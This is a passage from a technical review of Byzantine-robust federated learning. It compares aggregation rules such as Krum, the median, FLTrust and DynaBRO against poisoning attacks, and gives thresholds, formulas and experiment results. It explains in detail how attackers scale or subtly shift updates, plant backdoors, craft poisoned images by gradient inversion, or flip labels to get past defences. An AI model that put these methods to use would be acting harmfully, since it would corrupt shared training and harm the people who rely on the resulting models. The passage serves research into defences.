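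S increases only when the set of attackers changes between two gradient computations in the same round. Dorfman and colleagues give the example of data poisoning, where some of a client's gradients come from poisoned examples and others from clean ones. A fixed minority can attack in every round while S stays at zero. It can also attack on and off without increasing S, since a Byzantine participant is free to send honest updates. Even a complete change of attackers between rounds adds nothing to S, because DynaBRO carries no gradients over from one round to the next.

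This is compatible with Karimireddy and colleagues' impossibility result for attackers who change every round, because each DynaBRO round contains several gradient computations and the set of attackers must stay the same throughout the round.

The experiments compared momentum with DynaBRO's estimator, run without its safety check. On handwritten digits, 8 of 17 clients were malicious, and a new random set of eight took over at regular intervals. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable at every interval tested, the shortest being five rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9, which averages over about ten rounds, still did well when it changed every 20. In a harder test on colour photographs, up to 18 of 25 clients could be malicious at once. DynaBRO did much better than momentum in two of three configurations and slightly worse in the one with the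 fewest malicious clients.

The proof assumes that all clients draw from the same data and that the noise in a gradient never exceeds a limit the server knows. These assumptions fit machines in a shared computing project better than hospitals or phones. DynaBRO also occasionally requires clients to compute thousands of gradients in one round, which a phone could hardly do.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

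Because the server samples different clients each round, the share of attackers varies and sometimes reaches one half or more. In those rounds, no aggregation rule that uses only that round's updates can limit the error. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients, at least five are malicious in about 0.16% of rounds. A run of 500 rounds has a 56% chance of containing at least one such round, and a run of 10,000 contains about 16 on average.

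Allouah and colleagues' 2024 work on client sampling starts with the extreme case of one client per round. Training is then safe only if the server never picks a malicious client. If a share δ of clients is malicious, the probability of this over T rounds is (1 − δ)ᵀ. At δ = 0.1%, it is 61% over 500 rounds and less than 1% over 5,000.

Sampling more clients per round quickly lowers the risk that malicious clients make up at least half of the sample. Allouah and colleagues derive a sample size that keeps them below half in every round of a run, with any chosen probability. The table applies their formula with that probability set to 99%.

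| Malicious share of all clients | 500 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 10% | 26 | 32 | 41 |
| 20% | 57 | 71 | 91 |
| 40% | 601 | 747 | 973 |

The number of clients a server must sample per round to make a malicious majority unlikely throughout training grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it rises steeply as the malicious share of clients approaches one half. Malicious majorities are therefore mainly a problem for small samples. If a server combined updates from 6,500 phones per round, as in the recent Gboard model, malicious phones would almost never be the majority in a round, even if they made up 40% of all phones.

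The formula is conservative. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues found that training over 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the 57 in the table.

An attacker can still influence training without a majority in any round, and the server has to set its robust rule for the worst round it expects. With 10% malicious clients and 26 clients sampled in each of 500 rounds, it must allow for 11 malicious updates in a round, or 42%. The bound on the error that remains after long training is proportional to this share, so it is about four times as large as it would be at the true share of 10%. Larger samples bring the share the server must allow for closer to the true one, with diminishing returns. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious, the benefit levels off at about 200 clients per round.

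Part of the remaining error comes from batch noise. Momentum helps little when the server rarely selects the same client twice, but Allouah and colleagues find that more local steps per round also reduce this part, provided the steps are short enough.

### Limiting the damage from such a round

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that some rounds will have a malicious majority and limit the damage it can do. The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, the sampled clients send only the change in their gradients since the last step. If the loss is smooth, that change is at most a constant L times the distance the model has just moved, so the server clips each reply to a small multiple of that distance. This limits how far the estimate can shift even if every sampled client is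 malicious, and the limit shrinks as training settles and the steps get shorter.

Errors in a running estimate would still build up, so in a small random share of rounds the server recomputes it from scratch, using a larger sample and no clipping. The proof requires this sample to be large enough that malicious clients would be an acceptable minority even if it included all of them. With 5 malicious clients out of 20, a sample of more than 10 is enough. With 100,000 malicious phones out of 100 million, the server would need more than 200,000 phones in one round, about 30 times the number in the recent Gboard rounds.

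This proof requires smaller steps when rounds with too many malicious clients are more likely. Such rounds therefore slow training but do not void the guarantee.

In one experiment, 15 honest and 5 malicious clients trained a simple classifier, with four clients sampled per round. The malicious clients behaved honestly unless they were a majority of the sampled clients, which works out to about one round in 31. In those rounds, they tried to send the model back to its starting point. This was enough to keep the model stuck there when the server used a robust median-based rule without clipping. With clipping, the model converged to the exact solution.

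The difference follows from the clean step model at the start of this section. A corrupted update that cancels all progress needs to occur only once per recovery period to stall training. Clipping limits the size of that update.

The guarantee depends on clients occasionally computing gradients over all their data, or over very large batches. Allouah and colleagues object that the remaining error grows as these full computations become rarer, and can be very large when clients hold a lot of data. Malinovsky and colleagues switch to momentum for neural networks, where their original type of method works poorly. Clipping still helped, and every robust rule they tested failed under the same attack without it, but they have no proof for the momentum version.

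Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, prevent malicious majorities by having the server store the last momentum it received from every client. In each round, the server applies a robust rule to both the fresh updates and the stored ones. If 20% of all clients are malicious, they supply 20% of what the server combines, whichever clients are sampled. In a test with 25 clients, five malicious, and an average of 2.5 sampled per round, two standard methods collapsed in the first pass over the data. The new method kept training and was the most accurate in most settings, though it did poorly with some robust rules.

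The proof covers much less than this experiment. With a typical constant for the robust rule, Otsuka and colleagues calculate that their theorem allows a malicious share of only about one in 600 when few clients take part in each round. The theorem also requires a fixed set of honest clients, which is why memory helps here but fails against attackers who rotate. The server must also store a vector as long as the model for every client, which is easy for 25 clients but not for 100 million phones that may each take part once.

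All these calculations assume that the server picks every client with equal probability. But an attacker can make its own phones available all day by keeping them idle, charging and on wi-fi. If malicious phones are 1% of the population but are available ten times as often as honest ones, they make up about 9% of the phones the server can choose from. By Allouah and colleagues' formula, a run of 10,000 rounds then needs 30 clients per round instead of 12. Malinovsky and colleagues list unequal sampling among the questions their work leaves open.

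## Simulations with a few malicious clients in every round

The proofs describe worst cases, and their constants are often too loose to predict how an attack will affect a particular neural network. Researchers have therefore trained networks with a fixed number of malicious clients, which can send any update in every round, and measured the damage. Nearly all these networks are small classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing, tiny photographs or shopping records, so the percentages below may not apply to large models.

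### One enlarged update among ten

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a classifier of clothing pictures. The attacker wanted the model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker and to get everything else right. The malicious client computed an update that caused this error, then multiplied it by ten to undo the dilution from averaging. The model's confidence in the wrong label was 63% in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4, and its overall accuracy still reached a good level.

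A server that tested each update separately could have caught this attack, because the malicious update made the model much less accurate. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore built a version that alternates between causing the error and imitating an honest update. It passed checks on accuracy and on distance from the other updates, but it worked more slowly. The model's confidence in the wrong answer was 34% in round 3 and 88% in round 4.

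Robust aggregation did not stop the attacker. Krum uses a single client's update without averaging, so there was little dilution to overcome and doubling the malicious update was enough. Krum selected the imitating version in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model produced the wrong label while keeping its general accuracy. It selected the cruder version in 34 of 40 rounds, which left the model nearly useless. Against the coordinate-wise median, the cruder version reached a confidence of about 90% in 11 of 14 rounds without enlarging the update, but the imitating version failed.

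One malicious client in ten is well within Krum's intended tolerance. But a convergence guarantee does not rule out a change that barely affects the loss on honest data, such as causing the model to mislabel one sandal. Bhagoji and colleagues also point out that neural networks generally do not meet the conditions of such proofs.

With ten clients, the attacker's share cannot be lower than 10%. In a second experiment, one of 100 clients was malicious and the server sampled ten per round. The attacker therefore took part in about one round in ten and sent about 1% of all updates, although it sent 10% of the updates in each round it joined. The wrong label sometimes disappeared when only honest clients reported, but it was present at the end of training.

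### Small shifts that pass for honest noise

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, took the opposite approach, with many malicious clients that each deviate only slightly. For every parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all its clients send

μ + zσ

for a small number z. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's updates. If all clients hold similar data, it can estimate μ and σ from the honest updates its own clients would have sent.

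If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them are more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a malicious value at μ + σ is not an outlier. The largest z at which a malicious value of μ + zσ still controls the median depends on how many clients are malicious. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker needs two honest values above its own to make its value the median. Among 26 honest clients, about two will be more than 1.43σ above the mean, so z can be 1.43. (Baruch and colleagues give 1.75 because they divide the two by all 50 clients. Zhang and colleagues' version of the formula uses only the honest clients.) With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the limit falls to 0.36.

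The main experiments used 51 clients, up to 12 of them malicious, and shifts of 1σ or 1.5σ. These shifts are too large to control the median of all 51 values, but they still did a lot of damage. Bulyan is vulnerable because its first stage discards many honest updates, so malicious ones can make up nearly half of those that remain.

A simplified calculation shows why Krum is even more vulnerable. Suppose the noise in each parameter is independent, and measure squared distances in units of the total honest variance. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2. A malicious update shifted by 1σ is also about 2 from each honest one, but it is at distance 0 from the other malicious updates, which are identical to it. With 10 malicious clients out of 51, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest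 score. An honest update scores about 39 × 2 = 78 and a malicious one about 30 × 2 = 60, so Krum picks a malicious update. With only three malicious clients, the scores are about 92 and 88, and Krum still picks a malicious update.

On a set of small colour photographs, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the clients malicious and a shift of 1σ, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum (to about 20%), 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. With only 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third.

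Averaging did best because when a fifth of the clients shift their updates by 1σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ, while Krum applies the whole shift. This doesn't make averaging preferable in general, since the attacker can have one of its clients send an enormous update while the others send the small shift. Baruch and colleagues suggest this combination for an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses.

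The same pattern appeared when the attacker planted a backdoor, with 24% of clients malicious and shifts of at most 0.2σ. On the photographs, the attack success rate was 81% to 95% under the three robust rules, but only 7% under averaging. With larger shifts on handwritten digits, the backdoor succeeded every time under averaging.

The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* summarises the result as a 50% loss of accuracy on three image datasets with under 25% of workers colluding. This figure depends on clients holding similar data, the malicious ones attacking together in every round, and the server using a robust rule that the attack can exploit. The loss also depends on the difficulty of the task. When every client shifted its values by 1.5σ, the digit classifier still reached 77.8% accuracy, but the photograph classifier only 17.5%.

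### A server with its own data

Krum, Bulyan and the median have nothing to go on except the clients' updates, so they fail when malicious updates look typical. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small dataset of its own, often fewer than 100 examples, which it collects and labels itself. In each round, the server computes its own update g₀ from these examples and compares every client's update gᵢ with it. If θᵢ is the angle between the two, the client's trust score is

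Tᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

The server scales every client's update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust score. An update at an angle of 60° to g₀ gets a weight of 0.5, and one at more than 90° gets a weight of zero.

Enlarging an update is therefore useless. Since every update that counts points at least partly in the server's direction, g₀, the combined update cannot point against it. Malicious clients can still push the model sideways, but they cannot reverse its progress, even if they are the majority. This is consistent with the limit of one half, which applies only to servers without outside information.

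Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets against attacks designed to defeat it, by an attacker who knew every client's update. With 40% to 60% of clients malicious, FLTrust's models were as accurate as models trained by plain averaging without an attack. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 4% both for plain averaging without an attack and for FLTrust with 60% of clients malicious.

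The FLTrust paper also proves that the error stays bounded for any number of malicious clients, but only if the loss curves upwards in every direction and the server's examples come from the same distribution as the clients'. The bound is loose for neural networks. With 100 examples and 100,000 parameters, it multiplies the noise in the gradient by about 60, so the case for FLTrust depends on its experiments.

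### A benchmark of older attacks and defences

Early papers usually tested a new attack or defence against a few others, under conditions their authors chose. In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on the same two image tasks, with every client taking part in every round. Eight attacks were model poisoning, and the other seven used poisoned data, some with manipulated updates as well.

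The benchmark weakens the claim that a little is enough. The attack by Baruch and colleagues lowered average accuracy across the defences from 95.1% to 57.6% on digits, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect on photographs to the formula for z, which gives values too small for those images, so the attacker would have to tune z by hand. Two much simpler attacks did more harm on the photographs. Sending random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3%, and reversing the update reduced it to 54.2%.

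To measure the effect of the malicious share, they trained digit classifiers with 5, 10 and 24 malicious clients out of 50. Going from 5 to 24 lowered average accuracy by about 35% under Krum, about 20% under FLAME, and only about 1% under FLTrust and DnC. FLAME is a defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. DnC looks for the direction in which updates differ most and discards those furthest along it.

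Differences between clients' data did more harm to most defences. The next table gives average accuracy on digits under the eight model-poisoning attacks, with one gradient step per round.

| Aggregation | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

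Without an attack, average accuracy across the defences was 96.9% when clients had similar data and 93.7% when their data differed. Most of the loss in the right-hand column therefore comes from the attacks, which are harder to detect when honest updates differ. The trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging in that column.

FLTrust was much less effective against backdoors. On the photographs, the seven attacks that used poisoned data had an average success rate of 46% under FLTrust, compared with 58% under averaging and 9% under Multi-Krum. A backdoor update can point in nearly the same direction as an honest one, so FLTrust can give it a high trust score.

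### Malicious clients that do not coordinate

Many attacks in the benchmark require malicious clients to share information or to see honest clients' updates, which would be hard to arrange across thousands of phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests an attack that requires no communication between malicious clients, so malware might carry it out on each phone separately. Each malicious client computes an honest update from its own data and shifts it in the opposite direction. The size of the shift depends on how far the global model has moved in recent rounds. Because honest updates resemble each other, the malicious clients all shift their updates in roughly the same direction.

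The following table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of clients were malicious. Without an attack, the digit models reached about 95%, and the models that sorted shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases reached about 75%.

| Aggregation | Digits, 100 clients | Purchases, 100 clients | Purchases, 10,000 clients, 100 sampled per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 81.4 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
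| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

SignGuard, which groups updates by how many of their values are positive or negative, did no better than averaging on any of the three tasks. Mouri and colleagues explain that defences like SignGuard and FLAME remove outliers, but the malicious updates in their study are just small enough not to be outliers, so these defences leave them intact. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately and remove at least part of each malicious update.

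Averaging did best against the attack by Baruch and colleagues but failed here, because these malicious updates are larger and directly oppose the honest ones. If a share δ of clients is malicious, their updates cancel the honest ones when they point the opposite way and are (1 − δ)/δ times as long as the honest average. That multiple is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. Norm clipping would make the larger multiples impossible, but this test averaged the updates without clipping them.

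Mouri and colleagues varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%. On digits, 5% was enough to break SignGuard, FLAME and three other defences, while earlier attacks needed 20% to do comparable damage. In the simulation with 10,000 clients, SignGuard lost 22.5 points at a malicious share of 5%. FLTrust withstood the attack even at 30%.

Multi-Krum lost more than twice as much accuracy with 10,000 clients as with 100. Mouri and colleagues attribute such differences to random sampling, which changes the number of malicious clients from round to round. If a server samples 100 clients and prepares for 20 malicious ones, about 44% of rounds will include more than that. In a simulation with 50,000 clients and 500 sampled per round, where the malicious share varies less, Multi-Krum lost only 15.6 points, though on a different task.

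The 10,000-client result also depends on Mouri and colleagues' generous assumption that the server sends the global model to every client, including those not selected for the round. By default, the attack uses the last eight changes in the model. With 1% of clients sampled per round, a client takes part about five times in 500 rounds, usually with long gaps in between. A server that sent the model only to selected clients would therefore prevent the attacker from seeing eight successive changes.

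FLTrust depends on the server's examples being representative. In the purchase task with 100 clients, when 70% of those examples came from a single class, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%, and the accuracy lost to the attack rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points. Mouri and colleagues also object that the server may not store client data in federated learning. This objection applies to their test, which took the server's examples from the training data, but not to a server that creates its own examples, as Cao and colleagues propose. Mouri and colleagues still recommend FLTrust wherever such a dataset is available, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

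### The smallest share that caused a failure

The next table lists the lowest malicious share at which each study describes a clear failure. A stronger attack might succeed with less.

| Study | Aggregation | Lowest share with a failure | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Averaging | 1% (one of 100 clients, sending 10% of the updates in each round it joined) | One chosen picture misclassified |
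| Bhagoji and colleagues | Krum, median | 10% (one of ten clients) | One chosen picture misclassified |
| Baruch and colleagues | Krum | 5% | Accuracy down by a third |
| Baruch and colleagues | Trimmed mean, Bulyan | 10% | Major loss, reaching about half at 20% |
| Mouri and colleagues | SignGuard | 5% | 22.5 points lost with 10,000 clients |
| Mouri and colleagues | Multi-Krum | 20% | 12.5 to 40.2 points lost |
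| Mouri and colleagues | FLTrust | None up to 30% | At most about 9 points lost in the three tasks above, at 20% |
| Cao and colleagues | FLTrust | None up to 60% | As accurate as averaging without an attack |

These failures occur with the share of malicious clients far below the theoretical limit of one half, but in almost all of them the attacker was present in practically every round. If 20% of 10,000 clients are malicious and the server samples 100 clients per round, the chance that a round contains no malicious client is about two in ten billion. If 5% are malicious, the chance is only 0.6%. Most of the simulations therefore give the model almost no clean rounds to recover.

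The simulations also let training run to the end, however badly it goes. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that a server would notice a severe loss of accuracy and could block groups of clients to find the cause. Monitoring accuracy would not help against the misclassified sandal or a backdoor, since neither affects general accuracy much.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a realistic share of malicious clients for model poisoning is 0.01%. The lowest share that caused a large loss of general accuracy, 5%, is 500 times that estimate and would mean 5 million phones in a population of 100 million. The 1% that was enough to cause one chosen error is 100 times the estimate. At 0.01%, the simulation with 10,000 clients would contain one malicious client, and 99% of its rounds would be free of attack.

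## Simulations in which the attacker can send only data

Attackers who could send any update did serious damage while controlling only a few percent of clients. An attacker who can change only the clients' training data has fewer updates to choose from, so should need to control a larger share of clients to do the same harm. How much larger depends on the model, how the server turns gradients into steps, and how often the attacker can change the data.

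### Updates that no data can produce

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The main network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked with such photographs has 1.6 million parameters, so its gradient is a list of 1.6 million numbers. For a given model and label, the 3,072 pixel values determine the whole gradient, so most lists of 1.6 million numbers are not the gradient of any photograph. An attacker can combine the gradients of several photographs, but it would need at least 521 photographs to have as many numbers to adjust as the network has parameters.

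Sending only data also limits how long an attacker can make a malicious gradient. To hold training at a particular bad model, the poisoned gradients must cancel the honest ones there. At a 1% share, they must again be 99 times as long as the honest average. If no permitted example produces a gradient that long, the attacker cannot hold the model there with that share.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a computable minimum for the share of poisoned data that any attacker needs to reach a given target model, and its experiments confirm the threshold. The minimum is specific to each target, so an attacker who will accept any useless model can look for one that takes less poisoned data to reach.

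### Where data can do as much as forged gradients

For some models much simpler than a deep network, data poisoners can achieve everything that forgers can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning. In this variant each user n has a personal model θₙ, and the server keeps a shared model ρ close to all of them. Training minimises the sum, over all users, of

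Lₙ(θₙ) + λ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

where Lₙ is the loss on user n's data and λ sets how strongly the personal and shared models attract each other.

Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their personal models, each a single number, stay at 0. The shared model settles at the average of all the personal models, so an attacker who joins as the eleventh user and wants the shared model to be 1 needs a personal model of 11. A forger would get the same result by sending the gradient −20λ in every round, which cancels the ten honest gradients of 2λ each. The data poisoner instead labels examples as a model with the parameter 11 would. With enough of these examples, training moves the poisoner's personal model close to 11, and the poisoner's software then computes a gradient of about −20λ by following the normal procedure.

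The theorem generalises this example. If a forger can bring the shared model to some target, then a dataset exists that brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the reverse is also true. The proof requires four conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is flat in every direction.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The forger's gradients settle down to a fixed value.
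- Any user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model close to the one they want, whatever the others supply.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. Deep networks generally don't, because swapping neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters. The theorem can still apply to a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed and the attacker can find inputs that produce any chosen pattern of activity there.

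The theorem does not limit the size of the poisoned dataset. In linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input values grow in proportion to the number of users and its label grows with the square of that number. A simple outlier check would find it. If the attacker uses examples with ordinary values, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of users.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker tried to make the shared model read every digit as the next one up. It succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images, 3.3% of the honest users' total. That percentage understates the attacker's influence, because the attacker was one of eleven users (9%) and the λ term gives every user's personal model the same weight regardless of data size. The poisoned images also contained pixel values outside the normal range,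 and an equally effective attack with valid values needed far more images.

The forger failed to take over the shared model when the system used the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead of its square. The plain distance limits the length of each user's gradient to λ, much as norm clipping would.

Robust aggregation does not always separate the two kinds of attacker either. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that the error floor set by differences between clients remains when the attacker controls only the data of f clients out of n. No gradient-based method can then guarantee an error below the order of

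(f/n) × G²/μ

where G² again measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ and μ how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A trimmed mean with momentum keeps the error to that order even when the f clients can send anything. A malicious client can hide by looking like an honest client with unusual data, and it needs only data for that. The result covers losses that keep sloping until they reach their minimum, which a deep network's loss need not do.

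If the attacker instead corrupts a share b/m of every client's data, the error is on the order of (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² is the noise within one client's data. So when clients differ a lot from each other, corrupting all the data of 1% of clients causes a larger error than corrupting 1% of every client's data.

These bounds concern how well the model fits the honest clients' training data. On new data, forgers can do more harm than data poisoners. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* studies a robust rule that averages the n − f most consistent gradients. It finds that data poisoners can increase a model's dependence on single training examples by f/(n − f), leaving out constants, while forgers who make up at least a third of the clients can increase it by at least √(f/(n − 2f)). With 40 malicious clients out of 100, these formulas give 0.67 for data poisoners and 1.41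 for forgers. With 49, they give 0.96 and 4.95. A forger can watch the training and react to it, while the data poisoner in this comparison must choose its dataset before training starts. When less than a third of clients are malicious, forgers still did more harm in a small numerical test, but nobody has proved how large the difference can get.

### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

Before Bouaziz and colleagues, researchers usually let forgers attack at every step but made data poisoners prepare their examples once, before training. Comparisons therefore couldn't separate the effect of being limited to data from the effect of having to prepare the attack in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues let both attackers act at every step, with the same knowledge of the model's current parameters, the training method and the aggregation rule. The attacker doesn't see the honest examples in the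 batch, but it can estimate their gradients from a separate sample of similar data. It then adds its own examples, which make up between 1% and 48% of the batch.

The data poisoner first works out the malicious gradient it would send if it could forge one, then adjusts the pixels of its images until their gradient is as close to that one as possible. Researchers originally developed this technique, gradient inversion, to reconstruct private photographs from the gradients that clients share. A matching photograph certainly exists in that case, but there may be no image that produces the malicious gradient, so the attacker has to use the closest one it can find.

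In a preliminary experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 points in a square instead of on images. A point's correct label was 1 if exactly one of its two coordinates was above one half, a rule known as XOR. They then took a single training step on data that also contained many copies of one mislabelled point. When the copies made up 10% of the data, the most damaging choice of point brought accuracy close to random guessing. At 0.5%, one step was not enough, but several were. Since the task has only two labels and two inputs, the result may not hold for harder tasks.

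The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. They used three malicious gradients. One reverses the direction of the average, another turns it sideways so that training stalls, and the third is the shift from "A Little Is Enough". Here the attacker chooses the size of the shift to move the combined gradient as far as possible, so the shift need not be small.

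Under plain averaging, all three kinds of forged gradients reduced accuracy to about 10% at every share tested, including 1%. This agrees with the proof that averaging cannot withstand even one participant who can send anything.

The attacks were less reliable on images. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a 1% share, the shift attack made training diverge in three of four runs, while the other two attacks slowed it slightly at most. Bouaziz and colleagues present this as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network useless. They also found that early stopping, which keeps the model version that did best on held-out data, limited the damage. A server that regularly saves its models could restore an earlier one.

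The result was very different with Adam, a common training method that divides each gradient by a running measure of how large recent gradients have been. The next table compares forged gradients with poisoned images under Adam and plain averaging. The ranges cover the three attacks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Malicious share of each batch | Best accuracy, forged gradients | Best accuracy, poisoned images | Epoch with the best accuracy, poisoned images |
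|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | About 10% | 66.3% to 66.4% | 5 to 6 |
| 5% | About 10% | 65.3% to 66.5% | 7 |
| 10% | About 10% | 63.6% to 65.7% | 10 to 19 |
| 20% | About 10% | 61.2% to 62.5% | 17 to 34 |

An attacker who could send only data did far less harm with 20% of every batch than one who could forge gradients did with 1%. Under Adam, a very long gradient does not cause a proportionally long step, so an attacker has to control the direction of the combined gradient. A forger can do this by sending a gradient long enough to outweigh the others, but the images that Bouaziz and colleagues found could not control the direction. At a 20% share, they still slowed training, which took between four and nine times as long to reach its best accuracy.

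The third setting combined SGD with Multi-Krum, which averages the gradients with the closest neighbours and was set to withstand a malicious share of 10%. The table gives the best accuracy under forged gradients and the proportion of poisoned images that Multi-Krum accepted.

| Malicious share of each batch | Accuracy, forged reversal | Accuracy, forged shift | Reversal images accepted | Shift images accepted |
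|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.1% | 41.7% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 15.0% | 0.02% | 91% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 91% | 87% |

Multi-Krum stopped the forged reversal at shares of 1% and 5%, but not the forged shift. It also accepted about nine in ten of the images made to imitate the shift. At 5%, half the share the rule was set to withstand, these images drastically reduced the model's accuracy. Images that got past the filter did not always do damage, though. Overall, Multi-Krum made the model harder to attack with data, but slightly reduced its accuracy.

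Bouaziz and colleagues compared images with any pixel values, images with valid pixel values, and images that also had to stay very close to a real photograph. The attack did less damage with each added restriction. An attacker whose images must look normal to a person would therefore need a larger share, or might fail at any share.

They also attacked a small Adam-trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. The shift attack only slowed its training. The reversal and sideways attacks made it useless, but they needed a much larger poisoned share than the 1% that was enough against the first network under SGD. Adam therefore does not protect every network from data poisoning, even though it protected the first one at shares up to 20%.

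### Changing only the labels

An attacker may be unable to change the images. A dishonest worker on a labelling platform, for example, can only mislabel some of the images they are given. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how much damage such an attacker can do.

They define its budget as

ρ = k × b

where k is the share of the batch that the attacker can relabel and b is the share of those examples that it actually relabels. An attacker with access to 10% of the examples who changes half of them has a budget of 5%. So does one with access to half the examples who changes a tenth of them.

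The effect of a single changed label is easiest to see in softmax regression, a model with one set of weights per class and no hidden layers. If x is the image and pⱼ the probability that the model gives to class j, the gradient for that class's weights is

(pⱼ − tⱼ)x

where tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Relabelling an image from cat to dog therefore adds x to the gradient for "cat" and subtracts x from the gradient for "dog". The attacker changes the labels that push the average gradient furthest against the honest one. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice is the best possible for a single step under averaging, though not necessarily for a whole training run.

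The formula also shows why such an attacker is weak. The experiments scaled every image to length 1, so changing a label alters that example's gradient by √2, or about 1.4 (ignoring the model's constant terms). An attacker with a 5% budget can therefore move the average gradient by at most 0.07. This shift is small compared with the honest gradient at the start of training, but it can matter near the end, when the honest gradient has shrunk.

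The experiments trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with six runs of 200 epochs per setting. Changing a small share of the labels lowered accuracy measurably on both datasets, and changing more lowered it further. Changing 5% was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Well-chosen labels generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. Norm clipping would not have helped, since the attacker's gradients were at most 3% longer on average than the honest ones.

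For the same budget, wide access often helped the attacker more than permission to change many labels. In a test on telling zeros from ones, raising b had little effect when k was small. Wider access lets the attacker pick the most damaging examples, which soon run out when access is narrow. In the 2024 theorem, corrupting a few clients completely can do more damage than spreading the same amount of poison over everyone, but that advantage depends on clients having different data. In these simulations all the clients had similar data, so the two results don't conflict.

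El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested the attack against the median and against a trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the values at each end. With budgets from 5% to 45%, changing labels did almost as much damage to the two-layer network as a forged shift of three standard deviations. This comparison somewhat overstates the label attack's relative strength. For the forged shift, 5% means 5 malicious clients out of 100, but a label budget of 5% can require access to much more than 5% of the data. The forged shift also had a fixed size, and adjusting it to each rule might have done more harm.

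When clients hold different data, robust rules may not be worth using against this attacker. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if the data differ enough, plain averaging has an error of the lowest possible order. In its experiments, robust rules did not always do better than averaging. Wrong labels can shift a gradient only by a limited amount, and averaging dilutes that shift. A robust rule may also discard updates from honest clients whose data are unusual.

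### New poison at every step

Bouaziz and colleagues, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, assume that the attacker knows the current parameters and chooses new poison at every step. In federated learning, the server sends the current parameters to each selected client. But malicious software that can read them on a phone and change the training data in time could probably forge the update as well. Someone who only types misleading text into a keyboard app can't see the parameters, and the phone may take several gradient steps on the same text before it sends an update to the server.

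The assumption also affects how to count the poison. Suppose the training set contains 40,000 clean images and training passes through it 50 times. An attacker who supplies 1% of every batch and makes new images for each step will have made about 20,000 by the end. The clean images are the same in every pass, so about a third of the distinct images used in training would be poisoned.

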